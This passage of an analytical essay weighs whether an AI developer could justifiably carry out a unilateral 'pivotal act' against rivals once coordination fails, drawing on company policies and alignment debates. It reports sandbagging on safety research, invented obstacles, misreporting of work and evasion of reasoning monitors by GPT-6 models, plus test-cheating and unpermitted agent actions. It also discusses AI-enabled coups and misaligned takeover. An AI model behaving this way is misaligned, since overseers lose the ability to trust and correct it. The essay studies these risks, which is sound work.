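Amodei wants Congress to require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a regulator able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. A government with these powers could judge the danger much better than one that relies on what companies choose to tell it. It would still be an awkward judge of whether governance has failed, because it would be assessing its own work. Officials who did admit failure might decide to take over the AI. If a government formally authorised the developer's act, the act would have a public mandate at home, but countries that had not agreed to it would see little difference from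 an unauthorised act.

Developers could also make this judgement jointly. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that he was considering a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. Companies able to organise such a pause could also consider whether wider coordination had failed. But if they trusted one another enough to agree that it had failed, they could probably agree to pause instead, which would leave only the danger from projects outside the group.

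Rival AI companies currently know too little about each other to judge well whether coordination has failed. In an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Rivals would also have a selfish reason to reject a justified act if one company would carry it out and the others would lose their businesses. The leading company could offer the others a share of the resulting power in return for their consent, but their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the act was justified.

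### Asking the AI

People might not be able to trust an AI capable of a pivotal act to judge whether coordination has failed, even if it could read every draft law in the world and forecast treaties better than any person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while being good at deception, which would make much of the key evidence suspect.

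Relying on the AI's advice about whether coordination has failed adds a risk beyond that of trusting it to carry out the act. If the AI is misaligned and would gain from the act, it has a reason to report that coordination has failed. A developer that would otherwise have waited for a treaty would then act, using a misaligned AI. Even without any plan of its own, an AI trained to please its operators might tell them what they hoped to hear.

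The AI's advice is safest where people can check it. For example, it could point out an overlooked clause in a treaty or a senator who had changed her mind, and someone could read the clause or call the senator. People could not check a bare estimate that coordination has a 3 percent chance of succeeding.

A finding that coordination has failed combines claims about AI with claims about politics, and different people can assess each. Evaluators could report on what the developer's AI and its rivals' AIs can do, and forecasters with no stake in any developer could estimate the chance of reaching an agreement in time. The developer would supply evidence to both groups but have no vote. This would take longer than letting the developer decide alone, so it would work only if the developer appointed the judges well before it needed them.

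### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Two leading developers have made public commitments that depend on facts about their rivals. In both cases, the company that wrote the condition must also decide whether it holds, though neither commitment is to a pivotal act.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring preserved the commitment, and the Charter on its website still contained it in June 2026.

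The Charter does not specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI. OpenAI would presumably decide, and finding that a rival met these conditions would end its own independence as a competitor. It could avoid the duty by concluding that the rival was careless, that AGI was further off, or that OpenAI itself was ahead. Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's present term, which ends in January 2029, so the two-year test is no longer remote, and the duty would depend largely on OpenAI's opinion of the rival's values.

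OpenAI's newer principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles*, include a promise to be open about when and why the company's operating principles change. They don't mention stepping aside for another project, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. A rival trying to predict OpenAI's behaviour would have to guess whether this document or the earlier one mattered more.

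### Anthropic's lead over its competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second justification. Under the old rules, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

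The current text, in force since 8 July 2026, contains two commitments to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
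- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk, it will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the conditional proposal is meant for. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. The company showed some willingness in November, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to.

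The policy is more specific than OpenAI's Charter about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they want to go ahead largely because other companies' AI makes the world dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, must also approve. The trust can also demand an outside review. But the test for whether Anthropic has a significant lead is whether the company believes it has one, and the policy sets out no separate procedure for deciding this.

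Those beliefs are hard to check even when they concern Anthropic's own models. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important research threshold, but said that reaching that conclusion took more subjective assessments than it would like. Judging a competitor's unreleased model must be harder.

Doubt about rivals also favours the company, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence. If Anthropic can't tell how close a competitor is, it has no duty to delay. Under a sensible trigger for a pivotal act, doubt would count against acting. Otherwise a developer could use its ignorance about rivals first to avoid slowing down and later to justify stopping everyone else.

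It also matters who can change the condition. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, and that the old version had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of something more binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The company revised the policy four more times between April and July, mostly in small ways. A developer that adopted the conditional proposal as company policy could likewise loosen the condition in the week it wanted to act, unless changes took effect only after, say, a year.

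### Telling a pivotal act from a coup

Everyone else would have to judge the developer too, and quickly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a small group could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused. AI that can do their work would remove this obstacle. The researchers are concerned about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

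A developer preparing a pivotal act could meet much of this description. Its best AI would obey a few people, outsiders might not know that it existed, and nobody else would have anything comparable. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to powerful capabilities. If these measures protected a society well against coups, they would also make a secret pivotal act much harder, including a justified one.

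The developer's stated intentions would be weak evidence of what it would do. General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in Pakistan in July 1977, promised elections within 90 days and ruled until his death in 1988. The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 promised elections within a year and held them on the first anniversary of their coup. An observer could not have told from the promises alone which group would keep its word.

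Better evidence would be a step that a group seeking power would refuse to take. The developer could have published its conditions for acting years earlier and let outsiders confirm that they had been met. It could stop its own dangerous research along with its rivals'. It could let independent experts verify that its AI would refuse any order beyond the announced act, and give somebody outside the company the means to switch the AI off. A group seeking power might fake the first of these steps, but would find the last two much harder to accept.

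These safeguards also give other people a chance to prevent the act. Someone who can switch off the AI can block the act, and a government that learns of the plan in advance may seize the company. So the more convincingly a developer proves its sincerity beforehand, the less unilateral its act becomes. But if it keeps the plan secret to avoid interference, governments will have good reason to treat the act as a coup and to resist it by force if they still can.

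Sincere developers would also face one of the same dangers as usurpers. One reader of the work on coups argued that anyone who seizes power through AI would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take that power, because they would have to rely on the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI handed control back afterwards, this would be good evidence that it was aligned with the people giving it orders, but outsiders would still have to find out what those people meant to do next.

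## Whether suitable AI would arrive too late or too early

However sincere a developer is, and whoever judges coordination on its behalf, it can act only if it has a suitable AI at the right time. Four dates decide whether it does:

- The capability date, when the developer's AI becomes able to carry out the act.
- The trust date, when the developer has good grounds for relying on its AI to carry out the act as intended.
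- The rival date, when somebody else deploys a catastrophic AI.
- The verdict date, when there is enough evidence to judge that coordination has failed.

The window for action opens on the capability date or the trust date, whichever is later, and closes on the rival date. Under the conditional proposal, the developer may not act until the verdict date, so that date must also come before the window closes. The table gives five invented timetables for a single year.

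| Capability | Trust | Verdict | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | June | February | December | The developer knows early that coordination has failed and can act from June |
| February | April | September | December | The developer has a suitable AI for five months before it may use it |
| February | April | December | September | The window closes before the developer may act |
| February | December | April | September | There is no window, because the developer can't trust its AI in time |
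| June | June | February | April | There is no window, because the developer has no AI able to act |

Four dates can fall in 24 orders. In 16 of them, the rival date comes too early for any window for action to open. In two more, the window closes before the verdict. The developer can follow the conditional proposal and still act in time in only six orders, and in two of those it has a suitable AI before the verdict. The orders are not equally likely, so the proposal's chance of working is not simply a quarter, but it does depend on a good deal going right.

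The dates also affect one another. If a rival steals the developer's AI or copies its methods, the developer's early success brings the rival date forward. The trust date depends on the developer's evidence as well as on the AI, because an AI may be reliable long before anybody can tell that it is.

### When the act takes longer than an agreement

A pivotal act and an agreement may each take months to work. Suppose a rival will deploy a catastrophic AI in December, and an agreement needs six months from signature to halt the rival's project. From June onwards no new agreement can help, so a developer considering the act no longer has to guess whether governments would sign one. If the act takes two months, the developer can start as late as October, which leaves four months when coordination has plainly failed but the act can still work.

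If the act takes nine months, however, the developer has to start by March, when governments could still sign an agreement in time, so it can't wait for a clear failure and still act before December. One participant in the 2022 discussion of Critch's argument thought such acts would tend to be slow, because even a superhuman AI's designs would take people time to build. If so, the developer will usually have to decide before the verdict date.

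Nobody will know the rival date in advance, either. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, which proposes a shared international AI programme, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became militarily or economically decisive. A cautious developer would therefore plan for the earliest plausible rival date. If that date is September rather than December, the nine-month act has to start three months sooner, even though the developer has learned nothing new about governments.

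This puts pressure on the developer to declare failure early. Near the end of the window, "we can't risk waiting to find out whether the talks will succeed" starts to sound like "the talks have failed", but the two claims need different evidence. Rivals' progress is evidence that time is short, but it reveals little about what diplomats are about to sign. If the rule allows the act only after coordination has failed, a developer that is unsure has an incentive to claim that it has. A rule that allows the act below a stated probability of agreement would at least let the developer admit its uncertainty.

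### Why a harmless AI would be too weak

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous, which he calls passively safe, could not carry out a pivotal act. If he is right, a developer cannot avoid the problem of trust by using a weaker AI.

Yudkowsky argues that, without AI, the developer can't stop its rivals today because they don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as it is. An AI that changes this must do something its makers could not have worked out themselves. He thinks this ability would extend beyond its intended use, since the best methods for solving one problem usually solve neighbouring ones. For example, a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue cars. The developer would therefore be running an AI that was able to kill everybody, and relying on its design to stop it from doing so. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts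 down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

Training makes this harder. Engineers normally make a system reliable by letting it fail many times, but a developer can't let an AI fail repeatedly at a pivotal act, partly because other people would notice. The developer has to train the AI on safer tasks that take fewer resources, then depend on both the AI's skill and its good behaviour carrying over to a task it has never attempted. Yudkowsky expects some alignment problems to appear only at dangerous levels of ability, including AIs behaving well to deceive their operators. A long record of good behaviour by weaker AIs might therefore do little to bring the trust date closer.

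One reader objected that it's hard to prove a negative. Someone else agreed, but found it suggestive that an act has to disrupt the plans of other AI developers. An AI able to do that could presumably also disrupt the plans of the developer that built it. This reasoning applies better to forcible acts than to Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers, who would not stop anyone. But participants in the 2022 discussion doubted that a limited AI could produce the uploads, because an AI that understood the brain well enough would have to be fairly general. One added that AI more capable than humans would already exist by the time anyone could run human minds in software.

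Yudkowsky also pays little attention to quantity. A weak AI might do only what people can do, but a million times as much of it, and some tasks are beyond people only because there are too few people to do them. Checking every large computing centre in the world for forbidden projects might be one. This is a gap in his argument if the owners of those centres have agreed to inspection. Using weak AI this way is less promising for a developer acting alone, because rivals a few months behind would soon have a million AI workers of their own to resist with.

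Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI would be enough for such an act, but draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody should attempt one alone. His main reason, given in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is the danger of getting such a large result from a single actor. He prefers a pivotal process, which can happen piece by piece. So even if Yudkowsky is right about weak AI, it doesn't follow that a developer should build a strong one for this purpose.

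### How much of alignment has to come first

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* focuses on how difficult it is to use a strong AI safely. It argues that most goals that don't specifically value human welfare would lead an AI to kill all humans if it saw an easy and reliable enough way to do so, since people are potential threats and use resources. An AI able to carry out a pivotal act is likely to find such a way. Its developer would have to remove this pressure or make the AI resist it, which the paper describes as very difficult.

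If this is right, a developer may have to solve most of the alignment problem before it can act. The plan then looks partly circular, since the pivotal act was supposed to provide time to solve that problem. Building an AI that can safely do one enormous task is still a more modest goal than building one that people could trust to run the world. But the developer would have to wait until late in the process to trust its AI, and a careless rival would not have to wait. For example, a developer with a six-month lead in capability that needs nine months more than its rival for alignment will never have a window in which to act first.

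Yudkowsky's very low bar for alignment brings the trust date forward less than one might expect. If he is right that a little more effort after reaching the bar would remove most of the remaining risk, a developer should nearly always make that effort before acting. If its chance of success is 50 percent now and would be 95 percent a little later, it should wait unless the chance of a rival causing a catastrophe in the meantime is above 47 percent.

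### An AI built for one task

In a discussion with Yudkowsky's colleagues, one participant was hopeful about building an AI that is superhuman at one kind of engineering but no better than a person at anything else that could be dangerous. Another agreed that superhuman ability in a single field might be enough for a pivotal act. With such an AI, the developer wouldn't have to wait for AI that surpasses people in general, and an AI that understood little about its operators would find it harder to deceive them.

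The hope depends on developers being able to control what an AI learns. The second participant thought developers would need to monitor the AI's internal state, shape the direction of its learning and watch carefully for pitfalls. This person thought that treating it as a sealed box and concentrating on containment would be nowhere near safe enough. So the narrow route also needs alignment research, though of a different kind from research on giving an AI good values: reliable methods for seeing what an AI can do and for keeping some abilities from developing.

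Commercial developers have little reason to build a task-specific AI. Each of their best models can write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws, because customers want general assistants and skills in one area often help in another. A developer that built an AI for one task would give up some of those benefits and might fall behind a rival with a general system. It might also have to start again if circumstances called for a different act from the one its AI was built for.

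### Whether delay makes the act bloodier

AI progress might be gradual enough that no developer is ever far ahead. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects this to make a unilateral act riskier and bloodier. The people in charge may then put it off, hoping for a safer chance. As they wait, more groups obtain powerful AIs, which makes the act bloodier still.

Herd fears that whoever attacks first will win, but also thinks a pivotal act would be hard. A commenter argued that these views contradict each other, because an attack that wins and keeps new AIs from displacing the attacker is itself a pivotal act, so such an act must be feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, by the same argument, the first attacker can't keep its victory either.

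Herd replied that a successful act can still be quite difficult. He accepted that the same abilities would serve for both, and restated his worry as one about who would use them and how much harm they would do. The commenter was right about feasibility, but a feasible act may be one that no decent person would carry out. A developer that rules out mass killing has to wait for an AI that can act without it, whereas a ruthless group could act sooner. If rivals' defences improve as fast as the developer's AI, the developer may never be able to act without mass killing.

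Gradual progress also makes it harder to say when rivals' AI would make it too late to act. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but he doesn't expect this to last indefinitely. He compares the situation with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. On this view, the danger grows with each new owner, and a developer can always tell itself that one more will make little difference. The conditional proposal would give the developer another respectable reason to delay, because it could say it was still waiting for a verdict on whether coordination had failed.

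### When a pre-emptive act would be necessary

Whether waiting is fatal depends on what conflict between powerful AIs would be like. Eli Tyre examines this in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, and concludes that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if conflict settles on a means of attack that meets two conditions:

1. Attack beats defence, or greater intelligence beats greater material resources.
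2. Someone can develop and deploy the means of attack either cheaply or quietly.

Tyre illustrates the role of intelligence with a drone battle between two AIs, one rated 100 for smartness and the other 150. If the less intelligent AI would need only a few more drones to compensate, the owner of the larger fleet is fairly safe from a newcomer with a smarter AI. If it would need a thousand times as many, a small group with a slightly better AI could defeat a great power, and the case for acting before such a group exists becomes much stronger.

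Tyre considers these conditions very reasonable assumptions because the combatants select for them. An attacker can choose whichever kind of conflict favours a small, clever, secretive aggressor, while defenders have to guard against every kind. Herd wrote that he had not yet found a detailed argument that addressed these scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion.

But attackers can choose only among the means that exist, and defenders also have choices. Governments can limit who owns large numbers of chips, which makes a quiet build-up harder, and they can use AI to repair weaknesses before anybody exploits them. Established powers would also have far more computing power than a newcomer, and so possibly more intelligent AIs. If intelligence gives an advantage, it could therefore favour the side with the most resources. Tyre's conditions also make coordination harder, since inspectors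 will struggle to find anything that a group can develop cheaply and quietly. Where those conditions hold, coordination is more likely to be judged a failure, but the developer's rivals may also be able to strike back.

### How much time the act would buy

Removing every competing project may still not leave people much time. One forum writer distinguishes between the time pressure that competitors create and the pressure that remains after they are gone. In the writer's example, Dave launches, with the UN Security Council's approval, an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects. Humanity would almost certainly have died otherwise. But for internal reasons, people must then very quickly choose the goals of a much more powerful AI that will shape the whole future.

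In the story, nearly all the candidate goals are good, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Under that goal, people would live long and happy lives while the AI gradually talked them into letting humanity die out over a few dozen generations. There is too little time to find the flaw. The writer concludes that research on which goals to give such an AI has to begin well before anyone acts.

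Such pressure might come from governments trying to seize the developer's AI, conflict among its staff, or millions of people dying of diseases that a more powerful AI could cure. The writer admits that a shutdown could make things worse overall if it let somebody carry out a terrible choice of goals. Another participant pointed out that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

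For a developer deciding when to act, success includes what happens afterwards. An AI that could halt every rival would be of limited use if the developer had no idea what to do next. The developer therefore has to spend some of the time before the act planning for its aftermath, which shortens the period in which it could usefully act.

### Acting now or in six months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a suitable AI while talks are still going on. If the developer acts now, the chance of a good outcome is 0.70. If it waits six months, coordination succeeds with probability 0.2, in which case humanity survives with probability 0.95. A rival causes a catastrophe during those months with probability *r*. If neither happens, the developer acts with a more reliable AI and succeeds with probability 0.80.

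The chance that waiting ends well is then

0.2 × 0.95 + (0.8 − *r*) × 0.80 = 0.83 − 0.8*r*

If *r* is 0.10, waiting gives 0.75 and is better than acting. If *r* is 0.25, waiting gives 0.63 and is worse. The two options are equally good when *r* is 0.1625.

A moderate bias can therefore reverse the decision. Suppose the true risk from rivals is 0.10, but the developer believes it is 0.20. It calculates that waiting gives humanity only a 0.67 chance of survival, so it acts at once. This lowers humanity's true chance of survival by five percentage points and gives up the possibility of an agreement. A complacent developer could make the opposite mistake: if it estimated a true risk of 0.25 as 0.12, it would wait and lose seven points. Errors matter less when the true risk is close to the break-even point, because the two options are then almost equally good.

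Forecasters can easily expect suitable AI too early or too late. AI companies advertise their progress to customers and investors, which makes them look closer to a breakthrough than they may be, while forecasters might miss a secret government project entirely.

The break-even risk also depends on the other numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Wait if the risk from rivals is below |
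|---|---|
| Original example | 16% |
| Coordination has no chance of succeeding | 12.5% |
| Acting now succeeds with probability 0.60 | 29% |
| Acting later succeeds with probability 0.70 | 7% |
| Acting later succeeds with probability 0.60 | No risk is low enough |

Coordination matters less here than the AI's reliability. Even a developer certain that the talks would fail should wait if the risk from rivals were 10 percent, because its AI would improve in the meantime. So even if coordination has failed, this may not be the right time to act. The last row corresponds to Herd's fear that delay makes the act harder. If waiting lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.60, the developer does better to act now, even if its rivals pose no danger during those six months.

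Six months later the developer would face the choice again. If another delay would raise the act's chance of success only from 0.80 to 0.85, and the prospects for coordination were unchanged, the developer should wait only if the risk from rivals were below about 8 percent. Further delays become harder to justify as the AI's reliability levels off, unless the talks are going better.

### Capability and trust in 2026

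OpenAI's models offer some evidence about whether capability or trust comes first. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached it. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

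At first, alignment seemed to be keeping up. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. After the Hugging Face breach, the company had built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Yet eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* noted that a model can score better on such tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. If so, its good results are weaker evidence that it is aligned.

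OpenAI later found a problem that these tests had missed, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when they were presented as capabilities work. On real safety work, it had also abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

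Nate Soares thought this showed that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggested the simpler explanation that Astra treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. He said there was no evidence that it underperformed strategically. Even if he is right, a developer would have been relying on an AI that quietly did worse at safety research. This matters for the trust date because a developer in a hurry would probably use its AI to speed up the alignment research it still needed.

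The next model was worse in some respects. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* adds that it fell short in getting permission for its actions and in reporting to users what it had done. A developer that sent an AI to carry out one drastic act and then stop would need it to do all three.

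So alignment doesn't necessarily improve from one model to the next, and a developer can't estimate the trust date by extrapolating from past test scores. OpenAI deserves credit for noticing the problem and holding the model back. But it was able to wait, and released a successor seven weeks later. A developer that expected a rival to destroy the world in those seven weeks would be much more tempted to lower its standards.

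That successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in November. It also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for helping to improve AI. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Google Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

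Alignment did not improve to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when it described its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that because tests become more misleading as models improve, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. Whether or not he is right, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is poor evidence of how it would behave during a real pivotal act.

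OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached the trust date even for ordinary research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it is developing a model. It therefore relies heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A model that carried out a pivotal act would have to work outside isolation, so isolation would no longer protect anyone.

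Independent testers have also found that AI is becoming more capable while its restraint remains doubtful. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking real actions without permission in 10 of 122 test runs, according to UA.News. Some of the tasks were very hard or impossible as set, which may have encouraged the agents to look for workarounds. In December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed its hardest cyber test in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Specialists had taken five months to build the test, and the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for at least several more months.

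None of this shows that any AI can carry out a pivotal act. The institute switched off the model's safeguards and tested it on a simulated company network that was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security team watching it. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Breaking into computers is also very different from preventing everyone in the world from building a catastrophic AI, which would require defeating many prepared opponents and stopping them from starting again.

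The evidence therefore concerns only the order of the first two dates, and only in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's models reached the company's highest danger level before it could rely on their alignment. If the same happens with the abilities that a pivotal act needs, a developer will for a time have an AI that could carry out the act but that it has no good reason to trust. A rival may be catching up during that time, and the conditional proposal would still require the developer to wait, even if coordination had already failed.

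## What the plan does before it is triggered

While a developer waits for a verdict on coordination, it already has a plan to stop its rivals, and other people may react to that plan long before anyone carries it out. In 2022 Critch objected to the intention as well as the act, because he thought the intention would do harm even if nothing came of it. He imagined an organisation that means to use its AI to shut down every other AGI project by force, and predicted several effects:

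- Distrust outside: the organisation has to hire people who accept a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. They find it hard to collaborate in good faith, and other institutions avoid them.
- Distrust inside: as the staff grows and people come and go, the feeling of "us against the world" fades. Colleagues start to take a newcomer's doubts for disloyalty.
- Rash action: once the organisation has a powerful AI, its staff feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down.
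- Racing: companies compete harder for control over the future, and for the chance to apply their own theories of alignment.
- Fear: people who leave take the news with them. Rivals learn that the organisation is willing to violate their property, and worry that an operation against their equipment could go wrong and injure them.

Critch gave no example of an organisation that had suffered these effects. He believed that the leading companies had no such plan, so there was little to observe. He wanted humanity to have a way to stop a runaway AI in an emergency, but did not want AGI developers to plan it.

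His objection applies to conditional plans too. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* attributes the side effects to institutions "aiming or willing" to carry out a pivotal act, and a developer that would act if coordination failed is willing. The condition makes some of these side effects smaller, but not others.

### How much the condition helps

The condition probably does most to reduce distrust outside the company. A developer that prefers an agreement can join talks and share its safety research sincerely, whereas one that has already decided to act has little reason to join talks except to hide its plans. Rivals also gain some influence over what happens to them, because they can make the act less likely by accepting limits. But they would still be negotiating with a company that stands to gain enormous power if the talks fail.

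Putting treaties first would make hiring easier, because more people would be willing to work on such a plan. It could also cause conflict within the company. If some employees joined to help an agreement succeed and others because they expected it to fail, each group might suspect the other of slanting its reports on the talks.

The condition that coordination must first have failed is meant to prevent rash action, and it could do so if someone outside the company judged whether it had been met. If the developer makes that judgment, pressure to act will also be pressure to conclude that coordination has failed.

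Making the act a last resort hardly changes how much developers race, because the developer with the plan still has to build its AI during the talks, and its rivals can see this. The rivals can relax while talks go well, but they become more frightened as talks go badly. A frightened rival may then speed up or hide its work, which makes agreement even harder.

One critic of pivotal acts argued that an AI built to stop everyone else is undeniably a weapon, even if it kills nobody. The critic concluded that the plan could never be politically acceptable, because people dislike having a weapon pointed at them, whatever assurances its maker gives. A promise to use the weapon only if talks fail gives some reassurance, but only to people who believe it.

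They have to believe that the developer will keep to the condition and that whoever judges whether coordination has failed will judge well. Suppose coordination would succeed with probability *p* if the developer gave it time. In a fraction *e* of those cases, the developer would declare failure anyway, through error or dishonesty. If it acts whenever it declares failure, a rival should expect the act with probability (1 − *p*) + *pe*. The numbers in the table are invented.

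| Chance that coordination would succeed | Chance of a wrong verdict in that case | Chance that the developer acts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% |

An unconditional plan would make every figure in the last column 100 percent. A trustworthy judge cuts rivals' risk from 60 to 24 percent when they expect an agreement, but only from 90 to 81 percent when they expect the talks to fail. So the condition reassures rivals least in the situation its supporters designed it for.

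### Would rivals race anyway?

One reader of Critch's argument doubted that such intentions affect racing much, because companies already have more than enough reasons to race. This is plausible for the largest developers, which compete for customers and investors. The objection is weaker for the other harms, because commercial competition doesn't normally make a company afraid that a competitor will disable its equipment.

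The same reader raised a harder problem for Critch. An aligned AI might carry out a pivotal act even if its makers hadn't planned one, since almost any long-term task goes badly if the world ends. Rival companies would presumably realize this, so a developer couldn't reassure them just by renouncing plans for a pivotal act. They would also have to trust its AI to leave them alone.

Alexander's claim that a norm for good developers need not speed up a race depends on good developers recognising one another. Even if they do, they may still care which of them wins. Two well-meaning teams can hold different theories of alignment, and each may think the other's AI will kill everyone. Under a conditional norm, they also have to trust each other's political judgment. A team that is hopeful about a treaty has reason to finish before a more pessimistic team, if only to stop that team from ending the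 talks.

The norm also affects people it doesn't bind. If a ruthless developer learns that scrupulous ones intend to stop it, it has a new reason to finish or attack first. Alexander is right that keeping the norm quiet won't dissuade such a developer from seizing power, but the norm could change when the developer acts.

A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested a contract that might make Alexander's claim truer. Every signatory would promise to stop its own attempts if whoever built the first AI asked it to, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. The winner would then have to use force only against those who refused to sign. Signatories that trusted one another would have less reason to race, but signing and keeping such a promise is already a form of coordination.

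### Wentworth's demand for a comparison

Wentworth replied to Critch that a list of problems with the unilateral route doesn't show that the multilateral route is better. He said that getting the major governments to carry out an effective act together also has problems, and that Critch had not argued that those problems were smaller. Critch answered that Wentworth was looking at the act and ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand. Wentworth replied that his estimate, which favoured the unilateral route by multiple orders of magnitude, already included those effects.

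Wentworth is right that the choice requires a comparison, but his own comparison is extreme. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100. No act can have more than a 100 percent chance of success, so his claim implies that the multilateral route has at most a 1 percent chance. If the unilateral route has a 10 percent chance, the multilateral one has at most 0.1 percent. Anyone that sure about governments would need very strong evidence, and Wentworth later became slightly less pessimistic about them.

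The conditional proposal has to be compared with having no plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coordination has a 30 percent chance of success if no developer has such a plan, and that things still turn out well in 10 percent of the cases where it fails. The total chance of a good outcome is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 percent. Now suppose that the plan lowers the chance of coordination to 20 percent, and that the developer acts in the other 80 percent of cases. The plan is an improvement only if the act ends well more than about 21 percent of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21 is roughly 0.37.

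If the plan lowers the chance that coordination succeeds by two percentage points, the act needs a 12.5 percent chance of ending well, and if the plan lowers it by 20 points, the act needs a 30 percent chance. The harms Critch describes therefore raise the odds the act needs, but they don't automatically rule it out. They can also make those odds harder to reach, because a developer in a faster race has less time to align the AI it intends to use.

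### A good fallback can weaken the effort to agree

The plan can damage coordination even if nobody outside the company knows about it. Suppose a developer values successful coordination at 10, on a scale that includes everything it cares about. It gains 8 from coordination if its fallback is worth 2, but only 3 if its fallback is worth 7.

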